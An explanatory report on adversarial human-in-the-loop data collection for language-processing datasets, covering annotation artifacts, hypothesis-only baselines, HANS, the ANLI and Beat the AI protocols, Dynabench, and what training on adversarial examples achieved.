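# Adversarial human-in-the-loop data collection against annotation artifacts

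## What are annotation artifacts, and why would fooling a model expose them?

Adversarial data collection builds datasets for language-processing models by having people write examples while a live model answers them. The writers earn a reward for each correctly labelled example that the model gets wrong, and other people check the labels. Interest in the method grew around 2019, after researchers had found that models scored well on popular datasets partly by using accidental patterns in how crowdworkers (paid online workers) wrote the examples. These patterns are called annotation artifacts, and they predict the label only because of how people wrote or labelled the data. Researchers hope that people trying to fool a model will write cases in which these patterns give the wrong answer, and that a model trained on those cases will have to learn the task itself.

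### The two tasks

Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral with respect to "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to about 2,500 crowdworkers for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The workers read photo captions and wrote three new captions for each, one per label, producing the 570,000 sentence pairs of the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). For *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding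 through Inference* (2017), Williams, Nangia and Bowman repeated the procedure with 387 writers and premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs.

In extractive question answering, a system answers a question by marking a span of a given passage. One passage in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the right span is "gravity". Researchers score such systems by exact match with a reference answer (EM) or by word overlap with it (F1). The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD's questions had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five.

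### How artifacts get into the data

People who write NLI examples know the label before they start. Someone who has to write a definitely false caption for one photo after another soon finds tricks that always work, such as saying that nobody is there or that the person in the photo is asleep. Each example is correct, but when thousands of them share the same trick, a model can predict the label from the word "nobody".

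Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave these patterns their name and measured how much they reveal. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. A classifier that never receives the premise cannot be doing inference, so it should do no better than always guessing the most common label. This test is the hypothesis-only baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test independently with a neural network, and the two groups got similar results:

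| Dataset | Most common label | Simple classifier, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

To see where the accuracy came from, Poliak and colleagues computed p(*l*|*w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*), the share of each word *w*'s occurrences that carry label *l*. With three balanced labels, an uninformative word would score about 0.33. In SNLI, "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction over 52 occurrences, "sleeping" 0.88 over 108, and "no" 0.84 over 31. The pattern is weaker in MNLI, where Williams and colleagues found that 48% of development examples with a negation were contradictions. They suspected that their own models were using negation as a predictor.

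Gururangan and colleagues also found that writers of entailed hypotheses replaced specific words with general ones ("animal", "instrument"), and that writers of neutral ones added a purpose or a cause. Length also varied with the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, since the sample answers about the dogs already contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Writers may plausibly have been saving time, but this is inferred from the finished text, as neither group ran an experiment on the writers.

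The same study then split the test sets into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and ran full NLI models on both. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap suggests that full models also rely on artifacts, though some of the hard examples may be more difficult for other reasons. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses the hypothesis-only baseline, with ELECTRA, a pretrained language model from 2020.

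A high hypothesis-only score does not always mean an artifact. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. One of the six includes questions about whether the subject of a sentence was sentient, among other things, and the classifier correctly guessed that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. Those guesses reflect knowledge about the world, and whether that knowledge should count depends on the purpose of the task. The broader term "spurious cue" includes this dependence in its definition, since it means any input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task as intended. Artifacts are one source of such cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view, that in complex language understanding every correlation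 between a single simple feature and a label is spurious.

### The word-overlap shortcut

The hypothesis-only baseline can find cues inside the hypothesis, but not cues in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests for one of these. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails that the actor paid the judge. A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. The hypothesis "The actor was paid by the judge" distinguishes these two explanations, because it uses the same words as the premise but does not follow from it.

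They built a test set, HANS, out of such cases. It has 30,000 examples generated from templates, half of them entailments. They tested four models trained on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art. On the entailments, where the shortcut gives the right answer, BERT scored between 95% and 99% depending on the sentence type. On the non-entailments it scored between 4% and 16%, where random guessing would have scored 50%. It got none of the examples right in which the subject and object had swapped places. Crowdworkers found HANS hard too, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they were not using the shortcut.

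Crowdsourcing is probably part of the cause. An easy way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise, and Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that any NLI dataset crowdsourced in this way would encourage models to use the shortcut.

Question answering models can take a similar shortcut by picking a span from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about a quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence was about a different quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from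 75% to 36%.

### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Researchers usually build a test set by holding back part of the data they collected. The same people wrote both parts in the same way, so whatever predicts the label in training also predicts it in the test. The MNLI training set contains 2,158 examples in which the word-overlap shortcut applies and gives the right answer, and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. Those 261 are less than 0.07% of the training data. A test set of 10,000 examples with the same proportions would contain about seven, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

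When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, its accuracy on every part of HANS rose to 100%, while its accuracy on the MNLI test set only went from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that failed almost completely on reversed sentences and one that handled them perfectly therefore scored nearly the same on MNLI. Telling them apart requires an out-of-distribution test, whose examples come from a different source or writing procedure than the training data. HANS is one such test, but someone had to suspect the shortcut before it could be built.

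### The argument for fooling a model

Adversarial collection promises to find shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A model that relies on a shortcut gives wrong answers where the shortcut and the task disagree.
2. People who can see the model's answers can find such cases and write them down.
3. Training on these cases removes the shortcut's support in the data, so the model has to learn something closer to the task.

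*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) argues that because models exploit spurious patterns, even people without training might easily write examples that fool them. Those examples can be used to train a stronger model, which then becomes the target of the next round.

Relying on a shortcut leads to errors almost by definition, and results on HANS support this. But an error doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. A model may also fail because an example needs arithmetic or an obscure fact, or because of a quirk that no other model shares. Collecting a model's errors is therefore not enough to identify its shortcuts. The same problem raises the question of whether a test written to fool one model is fair to others.

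Adversarial collection assumes that people can find the cases that expose a model's shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues and Jia and Liang knew which shortcuts they were looking for, but a crowdworker starts with no such hypothesis and has only the model's answers to go on. Strong cues like "nobody" are easy to stumble on, but Gururangan and colleagues noted that even the most telling words were not very frequent and that the artifacts were diverse. The error rates in the first large adversarial datasets test this assumption, as do trials with expert writers and with helper models that suggest examples. The assumption is weakest when people cannot perceive the cue at all.

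The claim about training matters most, and the early evidence for it was mixed. After the HANS experiment, McCoy and colleagues checked whether BERT had merely memorized their templates by withholding some sentence types from the added data and testing on those. Some types transferred well. But when they withheld the passives that are entailments and kept the passives that are not, BERT's accuracy on the withheld ones was 0%. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment. Jia and Liang had seen something similar in question answering. Training on passages with distracting sentences raised one model's F1 score on that attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor from the end of the passage to the beginning and changed the fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to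 ignore the last sentence.

Rules and templates generated the counterexamples in both experiments, and the examples were so similar that a model could easily learn a new pattern from them. Human writing varies more, but people who discover that a model takes "no" as a sign of contradiction may all start putting "no" into entailed hypotheses, so that the word comes to predict entailment instead. Randomized comparisons with ordinary data, experiments that run for many rounds, and artifact counts on adversarial data all test whether training on human-written cases avoids this problem. Comparisons with other remedies examine whether there are cheaper ways to remove the correlations that shortcuts rely on, and work on safety classifiers and chatbots tests the whole argument on tasks of more practical importance.

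### Three goals that are easy to confuse

"Better data" can mean a harder test, a dataset with fewer artifacts, or training data that makes a model more accurate out of distribution. Papers on adversarial collection often promise more than one of these. Nie and colleagues offered their procedure as a solution both to benchmarks that saturate too quickly and to models that fail too easily. In *Dynabench*, which describes a platform for this kind of collection, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) focused mainly on evaluation. They considered a model's worst case much more interesting than its average case, because the worst case is what matters in critical systems.

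A harder test is the easiest of these goals to achieve. If a test set consists entirely of one model's errors, that model scores zero on it whatever caused the errors, so difficulty is not evidence that the artifacts are gone. A low hypothesis-only score is not enough evidence either, because a model that sees only the hypothesis can't detect its word overlap with the premise. A dataset free of both problems could still be poor training data. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, warned that annotators might write unnatural examples or concentrate on a narrow set of oddities that models find difficult. A model trained on those examples could become harder to fool without getting better at the questions people ordinarily ask. For this reason, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection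 for Question Answering*, tested each of their models on adversarial questions and on twelve datasets from other sources, and reported the two results separately.

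## How does a round of adversarial collection work?

Researchers shape adversarial data through what they ask writers to do, what they pay for and which examples they keep. The *Adversarial NLI* dataset (ANLI) illustrates most of these choices. Nie and colleagues collected it in 2019 over three rounds of writing, checking and retraining, using ideas from two 2017 experiments.

### Two precursors

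In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) based a language contest on Build It Break It Fix It, a computer security contest in which some teams write software and others attack it. "Builder" teams trained systems, mainly to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. "Breaker" teams looked at the systems' answers on sample sentences, then took other review sentences and changed each one slightly, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. For example, a system that handles "I love this movie!" might fail on "I'm mad for this movie!" because it treats "mad" as negative. Each system failed in this way on 24% to 29% of the pairs.

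The breakers could not try a sentence, see the answer and try again. They also labelled their own sentences. The organisers later found some of these labels questionable and recommended that future contests have outsiders check them.

*Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) added live feedback and repeated rounds. The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, and called their method Mechanical Turker Descent. In each of five rounds, 30 workers taught a virtual dragon to follow commands in a text adventure game. A worker chose a series of actions, wrote a command that should produce them, and learned at once whether the current model already got it right. After each round, the researchers trained a separate model for each worker on that worker's examples plus a shared pool. They tested each model mainly on the other workers'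 examples, paid bonuses to the workers whose models scored best, and added everyone's examples to the pool. This discouraged workers from writing easy examples, which taught their model nothing new, or bizarre ones, which did not help it on anyone else's commands.

The final model carried out 41.8% of the test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for the same kind of model trained on examples from workers who received the same total pay at a flat rate. Most of the gain came from competition. When workers competed without model feedback and wrote the same number of examples as the flat-rate group, the score was 38.6%. Adding feedback raised it to 40.2%, and letting workers write as many examples as they liked raised it to 41.8%. However, the test set included examples from the competitions. On commands from the flat-rate workers alone, the model trained on data collected with competition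 and feedback led the flat-rate model by only 1.7 points, 47.8% to 46.1%.

In ANLI, Nie and colleagues kept the live feedback and rounds that Yang and colleagues had used, but they paid for examples that the current model got wrong instead of examples that made a model better. Examples that a model gets wrong are much easier to identify than examples that improve it.

### One round of ANLI

The following example comes from ANLI's third round.

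1. The writer receives a context, which serves as the premise, and a target label. This context was a short news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field during play and got into a tussle with a player. The players escorted it off, and the crowd chanted its name. The target label was entailment, which the instructions called "definitely correct".

2. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the label but might fool the model. This writer chose "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field."

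3. The model classifies the pair, and the writer sees the probability it assigns to each label. Here the model chose neutral, so the attempt succeeded. If it had chosen entailment, the writer would have tried again with the same context and label. The limit was five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. The probabilities show writers whether they are getting closer. If a new wording lowers the model's probability for the correct label from, say, 95% to 60%, it is worth pushing further in that direction.

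4. The writer explains the error. In this case the writer argued that a crowd chanting a name must believe that it knows the name, and guessed that the word "believe" had made the statement look ambiguous to the model.

5. Two other people judge the pair. Both chose entailment for the goose, so the example counted as a verified error. When the two disagree, a third person breaks the tie. This happened with the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which a writer had offered as a contradiction of a passage contrasting melee weapons with ranged ones. One verifier agreed, another chose neutral, and the third sided with the writer. If two verifiers agree on a different label from the writer's, theirs replaces it. If nobody agrees, the researchers discard the example.

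6. When the round ends, the researchers divide up the examples. The development and test sets contain only verified errors, and the goose example went into the development set. The training set receives the remaining verified errors, the relabelled examples, and all the attempts that failed to fool the model. The researchers then train a new model on this and earlier data, and it becomes the target for the next round.

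The first target model was BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For the second round, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, and expanded the training data with the first round's examples and FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. For the third round, they also trained the models on the second round's data. The first two rounds took contexts only from Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

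### What the design guards against

ANLI's writers still know the label before they start, just as SNLI's writers did, but tricks such as using "nobody" to write a contradiction no longer help them. A model trained on SNLI already associates "nobody" with contradiction, so it will probably answer correctly, and the writer will have to think of something else. Tricks that writers discover during a round also stop working once the model has learned them through retraining.

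Rewarding writers for model errors tempts them to mislabel examples, because a wrong label is the easiest way to make the model disagree. Nie and colleagues therefore paid the bonus only after other people had confirmed the label. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, but only 18.3% of examples were verified model errors. In each of the later rounds, about half of the apparent errors failed the check. Some of the writers whose examples failed may have been careless or dishonest, but the pressure to fool the model had probably pushed others towards sentences so close to the border between two labels that reasonable people would disagree.

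Another risk is that writers learn the quirks of one model. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two copies trained on the same data make somewhat different mistakes. In the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random to answer each attempt, so that a writer could not keep exploiting one copy's quirks. An experiment in *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of how large this problem is. When the researchers retrained BERT with a different random seed and tested it only on questions the original copy had failed, the new copy answered 19.7% of them exactly right. With RoBERTa the figure was 15.7%.

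Choosing a copy at random is only a partial remedy. An example still counts as an error if it fools only the copy that answered, and copies of RoBERTa share whatever weaknesses all RoBERTa models have. Kiela and colleagues began a fourth round on the Dynabench platform using two models with different architectures. They also asked writers to explain separately why the label was right and why the model might have failed. In the goose example, the writer's argument about the label is convincing, but the remark about "believe" is a guess that can't be checked without rewording the sentence.

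Some writers contributed only to the test set. A model can learn the habits of individual writers, such as how one person usually phrases a contradiction, and it would then score well on that person's new examples without having learned the task. Testing the model on examples by writers absent from the training data exposes this problem.

Because ANLI keeps failed attempts for training, most of its training examples did not fool the model. Of its roughly 169,000 examples, 9.5% (about 16,000) are verified errors, and 6,400 of those went into the development and test sets. Verified errors therefore make up only about 6% of the 162,865 training examples. Nearly all the others are attempts that the model answered correctly, and nobody checked their labels. Keeping them saves money because the researchers have already paid for the writing, and Nie and colleagues argued that people trying to fool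 a model write more carefully even when they fail. But when a model improves after training on ANLI, the improvement may come partly from these failed attempts.

### The question-answering protocol

*Beat the AI* used a simpler design. The worker reads a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, writes a question and marks the answer. The model then marks its own answer, and a program compares the two by word overlap:

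F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of the model's words that also appear in the worker's answer, and *R* is the share of the worker's words that appear in the model's. If F1 is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again. For example, if the worker marks "New York" and the model marks "New York City", *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 80%, so the model rightly wins. The rule is less fair to long answers. If the right answer is "gravity" and the model marks five words that include it, F1 is only 33%, and the worker wins although the model found the right place.

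Bartolo and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered incorrectly, whereas ANLI's training sets consist mostly of examples that the model got right. Bartolo's team also used static target models. They ran the procedure separately against three models trained on ordinary SQuAD data and collected 12,000 questions with each. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, which was the weakest of the three, an older network without BERT's pretraining.

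The researchers checked these questions less thoroughly than ANLI's verified errors were checked. Workers first had to pass a training task, and the researchers reviewed a sample of each person's work by hand. Anyone whose success rate fell below 80% lost access, and the researchers threw out all their questions. For the validation and test sets, three other people tried to answer each question, and the researchers kept it if at least one gave a matching answer. The training questions did not get this last check.

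| Target model | F1 on SQuAD | Questions that beat the model | Mean time per task | Questions that passed the answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5% | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 88.0% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 82.6% |

A task paid $2.00 and asked for up to five successful questions. People beat stronger models less often, but the differences are smaller than you might expect from the SQuAD scores. RoBERTa made far fewer mistakes than BiDAF on ordinary questions, but people still beat it 44% of the time.

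These percentages include questions that nobody else could answer, so they are not verified error rates. If the answer check had removed the same share of all successful questions, the rates would fall to about 52%, 40% and 36%. Questions written against stronger models were also harder for people, as the last column shows. When Bartolo and colleagues scored one randomly chosen person's answer to each test question, the average F1 was 78.5% for questions written against BiDAF and 73.7% for those written against RoBERTa. Some of the extra difficulty may come from questions that are unclear or have several good answers.

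### What a falling error rate means

The verified error rate is the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of examples that people wrote. ANLI's figures fell sharply after the first round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
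| Mean tries per verified example | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per verified example | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

Nie and colleagues interpreted the fall in the error rate as a sign that the models were improving, provided that the quality of the writers and the difficulty of the contexts stayed constant. But the contexts clearly changed. Between rounds two and three, the overall error rate rose by half a percentage point, while the rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell. The choice of contexts made a larger difference, 1.7 points, within a single round.

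The limit on tries also rose from five to ten in the second round. This can lower the error rate even if the model does not improve, because writers can spend more tries on contexts where the model is hard to fool. If half the contexts yielded an error on the first try and the other half never did, one context of each kind would produce one error in six tries (17%) with a limit of five, and one in eleven (9%) with a limit of ten. Real contexts are less extreme, but the same effect probably explains some of the drop from 18.3% to 8.1%.

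Other changes may have worked in the opposite direction. Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds became harder, which may have attracted better writers or made people try harder. Returning writers also had practice. If the writers got better while the error rate fell, the models improved by more than the drop suggests. The direction of the net bias is unknown. For a cleaner measurement, the same group of people would attack the old and new models on the same contexts, with the same pay and limits, and without knowing which model they faced.

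Papers can even differ in how they count verified errors. Kiela and colleagues reported a verified error rate of 33.2% for NLI on Dynabench, over 170,294 examples. Nearly all of these must be the ANLI examples, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 9.5%. The thousand or so new examples are too few to explain the difference, so the two papers must have counted differently, and neither figure is a safe benchmark for another project's error rate.

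### Dynabench

ANLI and *Beat the AI* were separate projects, each with its own software. Facebook AI launched Dynabench in 2020 so that many research groups could collect adversarial data on a shared website. It began with four English tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Visitors could try to fool a model in their browser, see its probabilities, and use an "inspect" function that estimated how much each word had influenced the answer.

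Kiela and colleagues argued that researchers would make faster progress if they stopped relying on fixed test sets, which models were mastering within a few years or even months. On Dynabench they could start a new round whenever a model caught up, and the rate at which people fooled the models would measure progress. The paper reported error rates of between 33% and 44% on the four tasks and concluded that language processing was "far from solved". It also warned that the rates were not necessarily comparable across tasks, since the interfaces and models differed. Comparing them across rounds is also risky, for the same reasons as with ANLI.

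In the same paper, Kiela and colleagues responded to several objections. One is that writers may concentrate on the latest model's weaknesses, so that newer models forget what earlier ones had learned. They recommended testing on every past round as well as on good static test sets. They also admitted that adversarial writing can be unnatural. In the sentiment task, they had some workers edit a sentence from a real review and others write from scratch, and the edited sentences were more varied. Finally, they said they could not guarantee that a test built against today's models would suit future ones, but that using a mixture of good models should come reasonably close.

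Writing and checking an ANLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for a checked example in SNLI and $0.64 in MNLI. Collecting the questions for *Beat the AI* cost about $27,000 in total, or $0.75 each. Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise as models became harder to fool, but suggested that a dataset could still be good value if it stayed useful for longer, though nobody could know in 2021 how long that would be.

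At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. In September 2021, Facebook AI (2021) opened the platform to outside researchers' tasks through a system called Dynatask. As *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) explains, a researcher writes a short file that specifies the inputs, the outputs and the rule for deciding whether the model was right, and the software builds the pages for writing and checking examples. By 2022, 5,595 crowdworkers had contributed 559,229 examples to 24 tasks.

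Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) had announced a system for evaluating models on more than accuracy, and some groups used Dynabench only for its leaderboards, not for adversarial collection. Thrush and colleagues mention a translation competition that had collected no data there. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on limited text, used Dynabench to receive and rank its entries, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

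Facebook later handed the project to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its MLPerf hardware tests. By 2023 Dynabench was hosting the leaderboards for DataPerf, a set of competitions in choosing and cleaning data, as Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes. MLCommons then merged the two projects into one working group. MLCommons' undated web page *Data-centric ML* still presents dynamic adversarial collection as a central idea, and says the group plans a major new task in an area such as safety. But the page lists no adversarial collection in progress, and the group's goals include finding sustainable funding and deciding how to manage Dynabench as a product.

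## What did the first large datasets show?

ANLI and *Beat the AI* provided the first large-scale evidence on whether adversarial examples make good training data. In both, models trained on adversarial examples became much better at answering other adversarial examples. On ordinary test sets, training on ANLI barely changed accuracy on SNLI and MNLI, and training only on the *Beat the AI* questions lowered accuracy on SQuAD. That drop was largest when the question writers had worked against a strong model. These results date from 2019 and 2020, and most of them come from BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned (trained further) on each dataset.

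### ANLI compared with the same amount of ordinary data

Adding ANLI to a model's training data also makes the training set bigger, and more data of any kind can help. Nie and colleagues therefore compared training sets of equal size. They took a sample of SNLI and MNLI and added either another 163,000 examples from those datasets or the 163,000 from ANLI. They also trained RoBERTa on all 943,000 SNLI and MNLI examples, and then on a set of the same size in which ANLI replaced part of the ordinary data. RoBERTa's accuracy on the development sets was as follows:

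| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MNLI, genres seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of SNLI and MNLI, plus more of the same | 45.1% | 26.1% | 27.1% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| Same sample, plus ANLI | 72.6% | 42.9% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| All of SNLI and MNLI | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| SNLI and MNLI, partly replaced by ANLI | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

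The three labels are equally common in these sets, so guessing would score about 33%. RoBERTa trained without ANLI did worse than guessing on the second and third rounds, where writers had been trying to fool RoBERTa models. Adding ANLI to the training data raised its score to about nine points above guessing.

Nie and colleagues concluded that a model learns more from each adversarial example than from each ordinary one. This is clearly true on ANLI's test set, but ANLI's training examples have an advantage there because they come from the same procedure and the same kinds of passages as the test examples. The SNLI and MNLI results are less informative because even the full 943,000 ordinary examples raised accuracy by only about a point over the smaller ordinary set, so there was little room for either kind of data to show an advantage. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained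 on the sample alone, so we can't tell whether adding ANLI improved accuracy on SNLI and MNLI or merely didn't lower it.

The same paper reported record scores on both older datasets. On SNLI, the previous best was 91.6%, and RoBERTa reached 92.9% when its training data included ANLI's first two rounds. But RoBERTa scored 92.6% when trained on SNLI and MNLI alone, so the adversarial data can explain at most 0.3 points of the improvement.

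Adding ordinary training data did little to improve accuracy on ANLI. When Nie and colleagues added the FEVER data, RoBERTa's test accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.0% on round one but barely changed on rounds two and three. This was partly because the target models in those later rounds had already trained on FEVER, and writers were looking for what those models still got wrong. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) similarly reports that 600,000 extra training pairs from MNLI and FEVER raised accuracy on ANLI by only 0.6 points.

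Adversarial data from one round did not help much with the next round either. The results for BERT show this most clearly, since it was the target only in round one:

| BERT's training data | Test, round 1 | Test, round 2 | Test, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

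After training on two rounds of adversarial data, BERT still did no better than guessing on the third. It improved there only after training on third-round examples. If BERT had learned to do inference in general from the first two rounds, it should have done better on the third. Adding the round-two data did raise BERT's score on the round-one test by 13 points, although round two also contributed more than twice as many training examples as round one.

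Some of the improvement came from familiarity with particular writers. Nie and colleagues had reserved some writers for the test set and called the difference in accuracy on those writers' examples negligible. Before training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored about the same on these examples (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%). After training, it scored 49.7% on them and 53.7% on the whole set, so about four-fifths of its gain carried over to writers absent from its training data. BERT shows a similar gap between the two scores. The true gap between new and familiar writers is somewhat larger than four points, because the whole test set includes the new writers' examples.

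Researchers still use ANLI as a test. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 71.4% accuracy over the three rounds, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 57.7%. On MNLI the same models scored 81.5% and 74.2%, respectively.

### Verified errors and failed attempts

Nie and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of verified and unverified examples to find out whether successful attempts made better training data than failed ones. Models trained on verified examples did much better, especially in later rounds, where those trained on unverified examples did no better than guessing.

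The experiment can't separate the effect of checking labels from the effect of using examples that fooled the model, because nearly all the unverified examples are failed attempts to fool it.

The test also favours the verified examples, because it too consists only of verified errors. A model trained on failed attempts is trained on cases where the target model's habits gave the right answer, then tested on cases where they gave the wrong one. The result shows that verified errors are the best training data for handling other verified errors. To show that they are better training data in general, models trained on each group would have to be tested on questions from other sources.

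### Transfer from ANLI to other tasks

Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, and it scored 86.3% on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on nearly six times as many examples from SNLI and MNLI. They took this as evidence that the training data was good. However, RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT and needs very little ordinary data to score this well. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, trained RoBERTa on just 8,500 MNLI examples and got 87.5%. Those examples had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test, but ANLI had nineteen times as many.

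The same study tested whether training on ANLI first helps models with other tasks. The researchers trained RoBERTa and a similar model, XLNet, first on NLI data and then on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. For ANLI, they used a set of 1.1 million examples that also includes all of SNLI and MNLI.

| NLI data used first | RoBERTa, SuperGLUE average | XLNet, SuperGLUE average |
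|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| MNLI, all 393,000 examples | 70.0 | 67.7 |
| ANLI, SNLI and MNLI, all 1.1 million examples | 70.4 | 68.1 |
| MNLI, 8,500 examples | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| ANLI, SNLI and MNLI, 8,500 examples | 70.5 | 67.2 |

The combined set containing ANLI did slightly better than MNLI when all the data was used, but slightly worse when the amounts were equal. Bowman and colleagues described this reversal as a surprise, but it is weak evidence about adversarial collection. Half of the combined set is SNLI's photo captions and only 15% is ANLI, so a random sample of 8,500 would contain about 1,250 ANLI examples, of which perhaps 75 would be verified errors. MNLI may have done better simply because its texts are more varied than photo captions. The differences are also half a point or less, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The experiment does rule out a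 large benefit from adding ANLI to ordinary data.

### *Beat the AI* and the strength of the target model

Bartolo and colleagues made a closer comparison by matching the passages and the number of training questions. They collected 10,000 training questions against each of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and took 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. They then trained each model on each set, repeating every run ten times with different random seeds.

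Besides SQuAD and their own adversarial questions, they used two outside tests. DROP contains questions that require steps such as counting or comparing, and NaturalQuestions consists of real queries that people typed into Google. Bartolo and colleagues kept only the questions in each that have a span of the passage as their answer. These are RoBERTa's average F1 scores:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | DROP | NaturalQuestions |
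|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8% | 53.8% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 39.4% | 62.8% |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0% | 64.3% | 51.5% | 39.9% | 55.4% | 66.9% |
| Written against BERT | 75.1% | 60.7% | 49.8% | 38.8% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1% | 57.1% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 51.2% | 61.6% |

Training on any of the three adversarial sets gave much better results than training on SQuAD, both on adversarial questions and on DROP. On NaturalQuestions, training on the set written against BiDAF raised the score by four points, while training on the set written against RoBERTa lowered it by about one. BERT showed the same pattern, with smaller gains and larger losses. Its F1 on NaturalQuestions was 68.2% after training on SQuAD, 69.8% with the BiDAF set, and 62.4% with the RoBERTa set.

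Questions written against BiDAF, the weakest target model, were the best adversarial training data on almost every test set. RoBERTa even did better on questions written against BERT when trained on the BiDAF set than when trained on the BERT set. The RoBERTa set was the best training data only for questions also written against RoBERTa, and its lead there was just 1.1 points. These results suggest that adversarial data can remain useful after its target model is obsolete. They also show that harder questions do not necessarily make better training data.

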